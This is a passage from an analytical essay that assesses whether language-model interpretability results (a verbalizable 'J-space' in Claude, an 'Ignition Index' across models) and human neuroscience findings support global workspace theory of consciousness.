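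Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of the residual stream that a model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change there would alter the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 samples of text. This gives a matrix J for each layer. Combined with the residual stream h, it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary:

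scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final layer into predictions, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1. The researchers average over many texts because a pattern of activity might lead to the word "orange" in one context by accident. If it does so across contexts, it represents something the model is generally ready to say.

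Every token therefore has its own direction in each layer. The J-space contains all sums of a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, with positive weights. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity. Its contents are readable only between about 38% and 92% of the way up the model's layers. Below that range the scores are mostly noise, and above it they only give the next word.

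In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "rugby". To test whether other parts of a concept's representation had the same effect, they split each representation into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, although both changes were scaled to the same size.

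What enters the J-space also depends on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-space while it read the passage. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, the label appeared at several points in the same passage. The model used the information in both cases but made it available for naming only in the second. This is somewhat like the masking experiment by Del Cul and colleagues, where people could judge digits that they did not report seeing. But those people had been asked about the digit's visibility, whereas the first task did not ask the model about the part of speech.

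### A word halfway between two countries

Workspace theory predicts that an ambiguous stimulus will settle into one interpretation when it enters the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model words that were partly one country and partly another. A transformer represents each incoming token by a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers mixed the embeddings of countries A and B,

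input = (1 − α) × B + α × A,

and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1. In every layer, they measured how far the activity h had moved from the activity for pure B (h_B) towards the activity for pure A (h_A):

share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|².

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way up the layers, where the J-space begins to have readable contents, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at a threshold. The switch was about equally sharp in the layers above. At the most ambiguous mixtures, the responses to different sentences fell into two groups in the middle and late layers.

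These are the right kind of data for a claim about ignition, because they show how the response changes with the stimulus. Neither the threshold nor the two groups require a loop, however. Suppose that every layer increases the distance from the midpoint by 30%. A mixture with 52% of country A starts 0.02 above the midpoint. After ten layers the distance is

0.02 × 1.3¹⁰ = 0.28,

so the share is 78%, and after twelve layers it is 97%. A mixture with 48% of A moves just as far the other way. In the self-exciting unit described earlier, each trip around the loop amplifies small differences in the same way. A transformer uses a new layer for each step, and the process ends at the top of the stack.

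The two groups also differ from those in a brain at threshold, where the same stimulus can produce either outcome on different trials. A transformer produces the same activity whenever it processes the same input (apart from rounding), so the spread must come from differences between the sentences and countries. That variation is enough to produce two groups, as it is in any feedforward system with a steep response.

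A more serious problem for the workspace interpretation is that the switch appears in the residual stream as a whole, most of which lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space became sharp somewhat sooner and separated more clearly into two groups, but these are differences of degree. A defender could reply that ignition in the brain also amplifies activity in the areas that first processed the stimulus, so ignition should not be confined to the workspace. This reply is reasonable, but it makes sharpness outside the J-space compatible with the theory too. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who found sharp boundaries between stable regions in the middle layers of language models when they gradually changed one input into another.

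The mixtures may themselves encourage a sharp switch. In training, the model receives only whole tokens, never a blend of France and China. If it learns to correct small errors in its representations, it would treat a 60:40 mixture as a noisy version of the nearer word and shift it towards that word. This would produce the observed switch whether or not the model had a workspace.

### How much fits at once

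A workspace should also have limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 token directions are active at once in the J-space, but it holds fewer ideas than that. When the model had read only the word "shark", the J-space already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words already read at any point, counting all the layers in its range, and one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the entire list appeared after a few items, including words the model had not yet read. The simplest interpretation is that the model represents the category, and that this activates the individual words.

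When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour word was enough to remove most of the animals. This competition differs from the attentional blink because the new content displaces the old, whereas in the blink the first target keeps out the second. The difference does not necessarily invalidate the comparison, since people in a blink experiment are trying to remember the first target and the model had no instruction to retain the animals. But limited capacity alone does not predict which of two contents will be kept.

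A model's attention mechanism also lets it retrieve information from any earlier token without keeping that information in the J-space. So although category words stayed in the J-space long after the model had read them, the model could have retrieved the information again at every step rather than sustaining it. In the brain models, by contrast, information about a stimulus that has disappeared can persist only in the activity the stimulus caused.

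The dual-task result is closer to a human bottleneck. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model can hold two concepts at once when told to, even at the same token, but has difficulty when one of the tasks is a multi-step calculation. Dehaene and Naccache describe the loss of performance as moderate. The J-space therefore seems to have some shared resource, though not necessarily one that holds only one item at a time. People can also combine some tasks fairly easily, so a better comparison would increase the difficulty of each task separately and test whether performance falls in the same way in the model and in people.

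Others doubt that the J-space can reveal the capacity of a workspace at all. In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues point out that the method can only find concepts that correspond to single tokens. A model might have one representation for a sheepdog, or for a dog as the one doing the biting, without a token for either. The figure of six words would then reflect only what the method can detect, and the workspace could hold more.

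### The experiment Dehaene and Naccache want

Dehaene and Naccache nevertheless call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They accept that its contents are globally available, meaning that the model can select a piece of information and use it flexibly for many purposes. They also see preliminary signs that the model monitors itself. They are particularly struck that the J-space emerged from training, without anyone designing a workspace into the model.

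Gurnee and colleagues make a stronger case for global availability than for ignition. They found that the next layer amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, also specialised in relaying J-space contents. When they implanted a concept and asked the model whether it detected anything, it named the concept in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% after they switched off the 1% of heads that relayed J-space contents best. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the rate. The 2005 workspace simulation had nothing comparable.

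Even so, this broadcast is weaker than the one the theory describes, which reaches separate specialised modules. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found such modules. Butlin and colleagues add that the method selects directions for their effects on later output, so their wide effects are less surprising. They think the evidence strongly supports a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with. They want more evidence that these representations form a single stream with shared rules for entry, and still more before concluding that the model has a workspace with all the features of the human one.

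Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They wrote their commentary while discussing the research with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, and the Anthropic team ran further analyses during the exchange. In notes added later, they describe the mixed-country test and the dual-task result and say that both point to a system with limited capacity. They did not withdraw their reservation about ignition.

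Dehaene and Naccache call for an experiment they consider decisive, using a model that processes images. Researchers would show the model a picture at gradually increasing contrast. If the model ignites, the picture's contents should appear suddenly in the J-space at some contrast, while activity in the earlier layers should rise steadily. The researchers would then hold the contrast at that threshold, run the model repeatedly and look for two separate groups of responses.

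Faint pictures would be a better test than mixed countries for at least two reasons. A mixture always gives the model a full-strength country of some kind, so it tests how the model chooses between two contents, not how a single content becomes available to it. Masking experiments depend on the second question, because the digit is either visible or not. The model is also less likely to treat faint pictures as damaged tokens, because they are ordinary images, unlike mixed embeddings.

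In the second half of the experiment, running the model repeatedly on an identical picture would give the same activity every time, so the researchers would have to vary the input, for example by adding different visual noise to each copy. They would then need to show that the two groups of responses were not just the result of a steep curve applied to slightly different pictures. One way is to measure the spread of the signal in the early layers and calculate how many responses should fall between the groups if later layers only amplify it. A successful experiment would show only that the model has the signature. A network that merely classifies pictures could also have graded responses in its early layers and all-or-none responses in its late ones, so the experiment should include one for comparison.

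Dehaene and Naccache also proposed tests based on other findings in people, including exclusion tasks, in which a person has to avoid giving an answer that comes automatically. They regard these tasks as a test of conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a description that implied France and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed the France direction from the early part of the J-space range, the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid France about five times as often as before. Simple damage to the concept of France would not explain this, because naming should have become worse too. The result links the J-space to control over a response, but it is not evidence about ignition.

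### Whether Claude refutes the theory

Dehaene and Naccache equate being conscious of something with its entry into the global workspace. They anticipate the objection that if Claude has a global workspace but obviously has no experience, then a workspace cannot be what makes people conscious.

Their main reply concerns the word "obviously". They argue that the sense that something is missing often comes from a hidden belief in a non-physical ingredient, or in something only living brains can have. They add that our own experience may be a kind of illusion, a fallible model the brain makes of itself. If so, our certainty that we have something Claude lacks is unreliable.

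This blocks the refutation, but it is not evidence that Claude is conscious. Bridewell and Isaac's method of ruling out theories with working models leads to the same impasse. The critic's other premise, that Claude has a full workspace, is easier to investigate. If Claude does not have one, because it lacks ignition or separate modules, its supposed lack of experience would not count against the theory.

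Dehaene and Naccache list substantial differences between Claude and people, including the absence of a body, of lasting memories of past conversations and of activity that continues without input. The role of these differences is not entirely clear. If entry into the workspace is enough for consciousness, then lacking a body can change what a system is conscious of, but not whether it is conscious of anything. Dehaene and Naccache also suggest that successive layers, or the repeated production of tokens, might serve the same function as recurrent loops in the brain. A finding of ignition in Claude would then support the comparison, but it is harder to say which negative finding would make them conclude that Claude has no conscious access.

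### A score for ignition

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) tried to measure ignition with a single number that could be compared across 12 models. Nine are ordinary feedforward transformers from the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 families. Two are Mamba models, which are state-space models that update a running summary as they read instead of using attention. The last, Huginn, is a transformer that passes its activity through the same block of layers many times.

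Rahbar weakened the input by replacing each content word with a blank token with probability 1 − s, where s is the signal strength. He used six strengths, from 0 (everything masked) to 1 (the intact sentence). At each layer he trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property of the sentence from the model's activity, such as whether the sentence is grammatical. He then fitted an S-curve to the probe's accuracy from the bottom of the stack to the top:

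accuracy(ℓ) = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

Here ℓ is the layer, ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise and β is its steepness. The Ignition Index is the average steepness over seven properties and six signal strengths. It was 130.0 for the feedforward transformers and 68.7 for the state-space models. Rahbar attributes the difference to attention, which can send information from any token to any later one and so resembles global broadcast.

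As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels so that the probes had to learn random answers. The average steepness across 11 of the models fell from 113.1 to 11.8, and in six of them the steepness fell to zero. This shows that the probes were picking up real properties of the sentences, but not that the models ignite, because a gentle rise in accuracy through the layers would also disappear with random labels.

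#### The wrong axis

A more basic problem with the index is that a steep curve no longer means what it did in the masking experiment. There, it meant that a small change in the mask's timing made a large difference to visibility. Rahbar replaces stimulus strength with layer depth, on the grounds that layers stand in for processing time. The formula has the same shape, but a steep curve now means that a property becomes readable within a few layers.

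A system can change abruptly between layers without responding abruptly to stimulus strength, and the reverse is also possible. In a model where one layer works out whether a sentence is grammatical, probes below that layer might be right 50% of the time and probes above it 50 + 40s percent of the time, where s is the signal strength from 0 to 1. For every s above zero, accuracy jumps between two neighbouring layers, so the Ignition Index is very high. But accuracy above the jump rises linearly with s, from 50% to 90%, with no threshold. The stack that increases the distance from the midpoint by 30% per layer changes little from one layer to the next, but its final response to the stimulus is abrupt.

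The mixed-country test used the right axis, and Rahbar could do something similar with his data by plotting probe accuracy at a single layer against the six signal strengths. Six points would not describe a threshold precisely, but they would show whether the models respond to a weak signal in an all-or-none way.

#### Narrower than a layer

The numbers are also too large to mean what they appear to. An S-curve reaches 10% of its range where β(ℓ − ℓ₀) = −ln 9 and 90% where it equals +ln 9, so the width of the rise is

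width = 2 ln 9 / β = 4.39 / β.

Rahbar gives the same formula and expresses the result in layers. At a steepness of 130, the width is 0.03 layers. But probes measure accuracy only at each layer, not between layers. If the midpoint lies halfway between two layers, a steepness of 10 puts accuracy at 0.7% of its range in the first and 99.3% in the second. Raising the steepness to 130 changes each figure by less than one percentage point, which is too little for noisy probes to detect.

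Elsewhere the paper gives widths in units where the model's full depth is 1. A steepness of 130 then corresponds to a width of 3% of the depth, or about 0.8 layers in a 24-layer model and 1.6 in a 48-layer one. That is more plausible, but still near or below the smallest width that layer-by-layer measurements can resolve. The widths Rahbar lists do not settle the matter. For Gemma 2 2B, which has a steepness of 204, the paper gives a width of 3.8, while the formula gives 0.02. If he calculated a width for every fit and then averaged them, a few shallow curves could explain the difference, but the average steepness would then describe the typical curve poorly.

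When a curve is essentially a step, the fitting procedure can keep increasing the steepness indefinitely. Rahbar therefore capped it at 300, and 116 of the 504 fits (23%) reached the cap. By his counts, 94 of these belong to feedforward transformers and contribute about 75 points to that group's average of 130. If the cap had been 1,000 and these fits had reached it, the average would have been around 300. He shows that the gap between the groups remains without the capped fits, with averages of 77.2 and 36.4. The cap therefore affects the size of the scores but not the order of the groups.

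The capped fits occurred mostly at signal strengths of 0.2 or below, where at least 80% of the content words were masked and the probes did little better than chance. An ignition score should not be highest when the input carries almost no signal. The shuffled-label results that Rahbar plots come from intact sentences, so they do not rule out spurious steepness in heavily masked ones.

#### Two Mamba models

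The gap between the feedforward transformers and the Mamba models is also less certain than it looks. Rahbar lists averages of 111.5 and 78.9 for the two Mamba models but gives their combined average as 68.7, which is lower than both and so can't come from the same fits. Averaging the listed values gives 149 for the feedforward transformers and 95 for Mamba, a gap of 57% instead of the reported 89%.

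Rahbar reports a p-value below 10⁻¹³, but the calculation counts hundreds of fits from the same few models as separate evidence. If we rank the nine feedforward transformers and two Mamba models by average score, the Mamba models come second and fourth from the bottom. Two models picked at random would rank that low or lower 11% of the time (6 of the 55 possible pairs). The smallest transformer, Pythia 70M, has the lowest score.

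Rahbar had written down four predictions before collecting the data, and to his credit he reports how each of them fared.

| Prediction | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn has the highest score and Mamba the lowest | Recurrence amplifies signals, and Mamba has no attention to broadcast them | Mamba lowest as a group, but Huginn (111.0) below the feedforward average |
| Larger models in a family score higher | They have more specialised circuits | Scores rose and then fell in GPT-2 and Pythia, and fell in Gemma 2 and Mamba |
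| Stronger signals give steeper curves | Strong stimuli cross the threshold more decisively | Several models scored highest at weak or intermediate strengths |
| Scores jump during training when the model learns to copy earlier patterns, at about step 2,000 | This is the best-known abrupt change in training | A jump at step 256 in one model and none in the other |

The failure on signal strength is weaker evidence about ignition than it seems. In people, the steepness of the visibility curve describes how responses change across all signal strengths. It has no value at a single strength, so the prediction makes sense only after the change of axis.

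After Huginn's disappointing result across layers, Rahbar measured steepness across its repeated passes and obtained 234.8. He regards this as confirming a refined form of the prediction. Repeated passes are a better stand-in for time than layers, but a prediction is much easier to confirm when the researcher can choose the axis after seeing the data. The theory could also have supported the opposite prediction about Mamba, because Mamba carries its summary forward from one token to the next and is therefore recurrent in a way that ordinary transformers are not.

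### Sharpness outside the workspace

So far, the language-model results do more to show that sharp transitions are common than to support workspace theory. The Ignition Index does not measure the response to a stimulus, and in the mixed-country test, the switch appeared in the residual stream as a whole. If models would probably show such transitions with or without a workspace, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The better evidence for a workspace in Claude is the J-space's role in report and flexible reasoning, and that evidence does not depend on ignition.

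One result does favour the theory. The switch between countries becomes sharp at about the depth where the J-space begins, which Gurnee and colleagues had also identified from other statistics, such as how long the same word stays at the top of the scores. The switch could have sharpened much earlier or later. However, both changes might occur because the model has recognised the word. Until it has identified the country, it cannot represent that country in a form it could report.

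The adjective experiment suggests a way to separate these explanations. Models use some properties of a text, such as tense or part of speech, without putting a name for them into the J-space. Researchers could mix two words that differ mainly in one of these properties and ask the model only to continue the sentence. If the activity switched abruptly between the two at about 38% of the model's depth, the switch would not be a sign of entry into the J-space. If the activity stayed graded, and switched abruptly only when researchers asked the model to name the property, the case for ignition would be considerably stronger.

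A simple stack of amplifying layers would be even less likely to pass a test of competition. Researchers could find the lowest contrast at which a picture's contents appear in the J-space, then measure it again while the model works on a calculation. The workspace account predicts that this threshold should rise because the calculation uses some of the limited capacity, whereas amplification alone gives no reason to expect a change.

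## Whether the signatures mark conscious access in people

A network that reproduces a signature supports a theory of conscious access only if the signature has something to do with access in people. Suppose that a match has a probability of 0.9 under workspace theory and 0.2 under a rival, a likelihood ratio of 4.5, provided that the signature marks access. Suppose also that there is an even chance that it marks something else, such as the work of preparing a report, and that both theories then give the match a probability of 0.5. The ratio falls to

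(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.70 / 0.35 = 2.

Researchers who study the signatures in people disagree about whether access is all-or-none, whether late brain activity reflects access or reporting, and whether masking and inattention block the same process.

### Guessing or seeing poorly

Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) point out in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* that models of consciousness differ on whether noticing begins abruptly or gradually, so a firm answer would rule out some of them. Sergent and Dehaene's visibility ratings, which split into two clusters during the blink, favour an abrupt start. But ratings may depend on how experimenters ask for them. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard (2006) compared methods of report and contrasted Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion with the idea of a continuum of clarity,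 including "fringe" states of only vague consciousness.

Another approach is to have people reproduce what they saw, for example by picking the target's colour on a wheel. Researchers can then describe the errors as a mixture:

P(error) = (1 − g) × bell(error) + g/360.

Here g is the share of trials on which people guess, with every degree of the wheel equally likely to be chosen. The bell curve is centred on the correct colour, and its width shows how precisely people know the colour when they aren't guessing. If the blink made T2 look dimmer or vaguer, the bell should widen. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* (Asplund et al., 2014) found that the time between the targets changed how likely people were to perceive T2 but not how precisely they represented it. The result held for different kinds of stimuli, but only when people had attended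 to T1.

This analysis assumes that people sometimes guess with no information at all. *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* drops that assumption and models the answers of 112 adults in four tasks, including the blink and backward masking, with a signal that varies along a single continuum. The model easily fitted the data from every task.

A toy example shows how a graded signal can look like guessing. Sort the colours into ten families, each of which sends a noisy signal to the part of the brain that decides. The signal from the target's family is stronger than the others by d on average, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the person picks the family with the strongest signal. At d = 3, people choose the right family on 90% of trials, and at d = 1 on 34%. A researcher who treats the wrong answers as guesses would allow for lucky guesses and calculate

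share seen = (P(correct) − 0.1) / 0.9,

which gives 89% in one case and 27% in the other. The researcher would conclude that people missed the target completely on most of the trials at d = 1, although its signal was merely weaker on all of them. The wrong answers would even be spread evenly over the other nine families, as real guesses would be.

The success of the graded model means that errors resembling guesses are poor evidence for all-or-none access, so the case for it depends more on visibility ratings and brain recordings. That success does not show that access is graded, because the model describes people's answers, which could fit a continuum even if late brain activity jumps.

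The attentional blink may be all-or-none under some conditions and gradual under others. In *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, Karabay and colleagues (2022) again had people reproduce T2. People had no partial knowledge of the targets they missed when T1 drew their attention to a single location. When T1 made them spread their attention over more than one location, their answers were less accurate but still tended towards the right one. They propose an adaptive gate whose effect can range from discrete to gradual. A workspace network that always ignites either fully or not at all would reproduce only the first pattern.

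Masking raises the same problem, since some masking experiments find that visibility grows gradually. In *The delayed consolidation hypothesis of all-or-none conscious perception during the attentional blink*, Bowman, Craston and colleagues accept that the blink is all-or-none and support this with electrical recordings. They suggest that masking experiments reveal a continuum of strength in the brain when attention does not enhance the stimulus. Their explanation uses the principles of ST2, the model that stores targets one at a time and broadcasts nothing. So even if future experiments confirm that the blink is all-or-none, a network that reproduces it will not be evidence for a workspace over ST2.

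### Graded responses from units with thresholds

Noel, Faivre and colleagues (2019), in *Multisensory perceptual awareness*, asked whether networks built on all-or-none principles could behave in a graded way. Their networks have one unit for hearing and one for vision, each with an S-shaped response, and both feed an audiovisual unit. In the version closest to a human brain, the audiovisual unit sends feedback to both senses. Noel and colleagues turned its activity into a simulated reaction time:

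reaction time = 300 − 10 × (area under the activity curve) milliseconds.

A stimulus counted as perceived if activity peaked above 0.8 in the audiovisual unit and above 0.2 in the unit for the relevant sense. Across 625 combinations of settings, with 100 trials each, the average reaction time to a light and a tone together was 193 milliseconds when both counted as perceived, 229 when only one did, and 283 when neither did. The 229 average is closer to 238, the midpoint between the other two, than to either of them.

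They then tested 29 people for about ten hours each. A light, a tone or both, at the threshold of detection, came from near one hand. A vibration followed 600 milliseconds later on one index finger, usually on the same side. People pressed a button as fast as they could, then reported what the cue had been. The ratio of reaction times after correct cues to those after misleading ones measures how much the cue helped, with 1 meaning no effect. For double cues, the ratio was 0.96 when people noticed neither part, 0.91 when they noticed one and 0.86 when they noticed both.

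Noel and colleagues use the simulation to show that all-or-none theories are compatible with graded experience, not that experience is graded. Even the human result could come from all-or-none hearing and all-or-none vision together. Someone who hears the tone but misses the light has fully noticed one of two stimuli, which would produce an intermediate effect. The single cues are consistent with this. The ratio was 0.925 for tones that people noticed and 0.857 for lights, an average of 0.89, which is close to the 0.91 for half-noticed pairs. In the network, high activity in the audiovisual unit both shortens the reaction time and helps the stimulus count as perceived, so responses to perceived stimuli are almost certain to be faster. Reaction times are also not reports of visibility. To learn whether seeing comes in degrees, researchers would need to vary how clearly people see one stimulus.

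### The P3b and the work of reporting

Workspace theorists have relied heavily on the P3 wave, especially the P3b, as the mark of ignition in scalp recordings. But a visible stimulus is not enough to produce a P3b. In the standard task, as Salti and colleagues describe it, people look for a rare item among common ones, and the common items evoke hardly any P3b even though they are perfectly visible. Salti and colleagues also cite experiments in which a stimulus that people saw but expected evoked no extra P3b.

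Pitts and colleagues used inattentional blindness to separate seeing from reporting. People concentrated on a ring of discs while line segments in the background sometimes formed a shape, which many of them missed. After the experimenters had asked about shapes, people noticed them, though their task was still to attend to the discs. The shapes now evoked a stronger negative wave at around 200 milliseconds, but they evoked a P3b only when they became the targets.

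Cohen and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar result with masking, in *Distinguishing the Neural Correlates of Perceptual Awareness and Postperceptual Processing*. They showed people pictures of animals and objects, and timed the masks so that only some pictures were visible. People reported what they had seen on half of the trials. Visible pictures evoked a robust P3b on trials with a report and none on trials without one.

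Researchers who think conscious access happens late reply that the earlier wave is no better a marker than the P3b. According to Salti and colleagues, many studies found that visual processing up to about 250 milliseconds still occurs when people deny seeing the stimulus, so the wave at 200 milliseconds may reflect attention or some other preparation for access. This is a fair objection to the earlier wave, but it does not show that the P3b marks conscious access.

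What the brain encodes is better evidence for late access than how strongly it responds. *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts* reports an experiment in which people gave the location of a brief target and rated its visibility. It compares seen targets with unseen ones that people located equally well. Considerable information about location crossed the cortex in both cases, but from about 270 milliseconds, upper parietal and frontal regions carried information present only for seen targets.

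The same recordings are hard to reconcile with a simple picture of ignition. Salti and colleagues report that the brain's code for a seen target kept changing after about 160 milliseconds, as though the information were passing from one process to the next. The code for an unseen target was more stable and faded slowly, over about 350 milliseconds. In the self-exciting unit and the 40-area model, by contrast, successful ignition leads to a stable state. A chain of processes is compatible with a workspace, since broadcast should trigger further processing, but the existing simulations end before that processing begins. The experiment also does not settle the dispute about reporting, because participants rated visibility and could have used the late information to do so.

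The P3 is still useful. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* reports that the blink lowers people's sensitivity without changing their response bias, and that P3 amplitude tracks failures of detection. This is good evidence that the blink is a real loss of information and not a stricter criterion for answering. But the task required people to detect the targets, so the P3 may have reflected a decision about the target rather than access to it.

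### A split that needs no task

Sergent and colleagues (2021) looked for ignition when people did not have to report what they heard. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report*, they compared brain responses to sounds across single trials. Between 250 and 300 milliseconds after a sound, the responses began to split, with the same sound leading to sustained activity on some trials but not on others, even when people had no task. On trials with a task, this activity predicted whether people reported the sound. During task-free listening, the researchers occasionally asked people what was on their minds, and the activity also predicted their answers.

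This is the strongest human evidence for ignition, because it concerns the distribution of single trials and does not depend on a response. It also explains how the P3b can disappear while ignition remains, since the P3b is an average to which deciding and reporting contribute. A sceptic can still object that removing the button press may not remove the thinking, because people who are told to do nothing may silently note what they hear, particularly if someone might ask about it.

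The result changes what a simulation should match. Late activity that resembles the P3b may reflect a stage of decision-making, so a network whose activity splits at the right time without any mechanism for preparing a response is a better match for what Sergent and colleagues found.

### No second ignition when the picture disappears

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory, who agreed on predictions before other researchers collected the data. Its main report, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), covers 256 people who looked at clearly visible pictures shown for different lengths of time. The researchers measured the participants' brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography and electrodes inside the skull.

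On the workspace account, the workspace has to update when the contents of consciousness change. A picture should therefore cause ignition when it appears and again when it disappears, with little need for prefrontal activity in between. The consortium found information about the pictures in the inferior frontal cortex, and synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were looking at. Both findings fit the theory. But there was generally no ignition when the picture disappeared, and the prefrontal cortex carried little information about some features that people must have seen. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture lasted, and they did not.

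Workspace theorists have replied that people had no reason to attend to the moment when a picture vanished, because its duration did not matter to their task. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the result. It would be better supported if ignition appeared when the picture vanished once people had to judge duration, although it would then be hard again to separate access from the task. Workspace theorists also object that every picture was visible, so the experiment never compared access with its absence. This is correct, and it limits what the study can show about masking or the attentional blink.

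The theorists derived the prediction about offsets from the verbal theory, and it does not obviously follow from the networks that are supposed to implement that theory. Neither the 2005 network nor the 40-area model has anything that should ignite because a stimulus has disappeared. Either these networks leave out something essential to workspace theory, or the prediction is optional and its failure is weaker evidence against the theory than the consortium's plan implied.

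### Two ways to miss a target

Workspace theorists expect masked and unattended stimuli to fail to reach consciousness for different reasons. Masking should disrupt feedback within the visual areas, leaving the stimulus too weak to trigger ignition. Inattention should leave most of that local feedback intact but prevent the wider ignition. Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because masking usually hurt performance more than inattention did, so any difference in brain activity might have reflected the difference in performance.

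Noorman, Stein and colleagues (2025) removed this difference in *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms despite equal task performance*. Thirty people looked for two black figures, T1 and T2, in a stream of red ones. Each black figure contained three Pac-Man shapes, which create the illusion of a triangle when they line up, and people had to say whether the triangle was there. In one condition, T2 came 900 milliseconds after T1 and was hidden by a mask. In the other, T2 came 200 or 300 milliseconds after T1 without the mask, so it fell in the blink. Noorman and colleagues adjusted the contrast of the mask until people did equally well in both conditions. People's confidence was also an equally good guide to whether their answers were right in both conditions.

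The researchers trained classifiers on scalp recordings of the response to T1 and applied them to the response to T2. At 75 to 95 milliseconds, the classifiers identified which way up the figure was, and neither masking nor the blink affected this much. At 200 to 250 milliseconds, they detected whether the illusory triangle was present, mainly from electrodes over the visual cortex. Masking impaired this detection considerably more than the blink did, even though people's performance was the same under both. At 375 to 475 milliseconds, in the period of the P3, masking and the blink impaired detection of the triangle about equally, and the pattern resembled that of people's answers.

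A further analysis used classifiers trained on a triangle drawn with real lines to separate the response to the illusion from the response to aligned edges alone. At 200 to 250 milliseconds, the researchers detected the illusion-specific response during the attentional blink but not under masking. The evidence for this difference between the conditions is modest (p = 0.039) and weaker than the evidence for the overall difference at that stage.

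These results fit the workspace account well, since two early causes lead to one late failure, but they also fit its rivals. Some theorists hold that local feedback between visual areas is enough for experience. On their view, people in the blink may have experienced the triangle without being able to report it, whereas they never experienced the masked triangles. Noorman and colleagues acknowledge that their late marker may reflect reporting or decision-making. The marker also does not fully track what people know. When the researchers combined masking with the blink, people did better than chance even though the late classifier performed at chance. The classifier may have missed a weak signal, because scalp recordings are noisy, but the late activity it detects cannot simply be equated with access.

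A model that matches both the masking curve and the blink curve with one mechanism may therefore be matching them for the wrong reason. The single self-exciting unit can fail at only one stage, so it cannot reproduce the difference at 200 to 250 milliseconds, but a model with several stages could. To test one, a modeller could weaken the input in some trials and occupy the upper areas in others, adjust both until detection rates were equal, and then compare activity in the middle areas, which should be lower for the weakened stimulus.

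### How firm each target is

| Signature | How secure it is in people | What a model's match can show |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped masking threshold | The curve is firm, but visibility ratings are graded in some experiments and form two clusters in others | One way to get a threshold, whether or not access is all-or-none |
| Dip and recovery in the attentional blink | Firm, and a loss of sensitivity rather than a stricter criterion | A mechanism for losing T2 late, if early processing survives in the model |
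| Lag-1 sparing | Common for accuracy, though its size varies; visibility at lag 1 is disputed | How two targets get stored, not necessarily how people see them |
| All-or-none visibility in the blink | Disputed, and apparently dependent on how people spread their attention | Little, unless the model also produces the graded cases |
| Inattentional blindness | Firm as a failure to report, less so as a failure to see | A way for unexpected objects to go unreported |
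| P3b | Weak, because it can vanish when people see a stimulus but do not report it | A stage that may belong to deciding or reporting |
| Late split across single trials | The best supported link to access, though the evidence without a task comes from sounds | Ignition-like dynamics, but not broadcast |
| Ignition when a stimulus disappears | Generally absent where researchers looked for it | Nothing in the theory's favour until someone finds it in people |

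The best-supported signatures of access are therefore patterns of activity, but most models of the attentional blink and masking were fitted to behaviour. A demanding test would give a network no response to prepare. It would require the network's late activity to split into two groups across trials, and its middle areas to distinguish a masked stimulus from an unattended one. A network with simple self-excitation could produce the split. Distinguishing the stimuli would at least require separate stages that fail in different ways, although a system could have such stages without a workspace.

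## What interventions show that matching cannot

A network's output does not show which of its parts produced it. Its builders can find out by removing a part, or changing what passes through it, then rerunning the same trial. Removing parts is more common, and the results are easy to misread.

### A workspace with four slots

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, trained small agents to remember two cues, a colour and a type of object, while moving around a simulated room. The agent sees the cues briefly, walks through the empty room, and has to report each one when signalled, all within 32 steps. It learns by imitating a program that has access to the right action. Phua states that the agents are not conscious and treats them as reference versions of mechanisms from theories of consciousness.

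Some of the agents had a workspace of four slots, each holding 16 numbers. The number four comes from estimates of how many items people can hold in visual working memory. These agents wrote to the first empty slot, and the contents of all the slots went to the layers that chose an action. For comparison, Phua trained a feedforward agent and a recurrent agent, neither of which had a workspace. Cue information entered only through the workspace, so these two agents never received it.

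Phua then took slots away from trained workspace agents.

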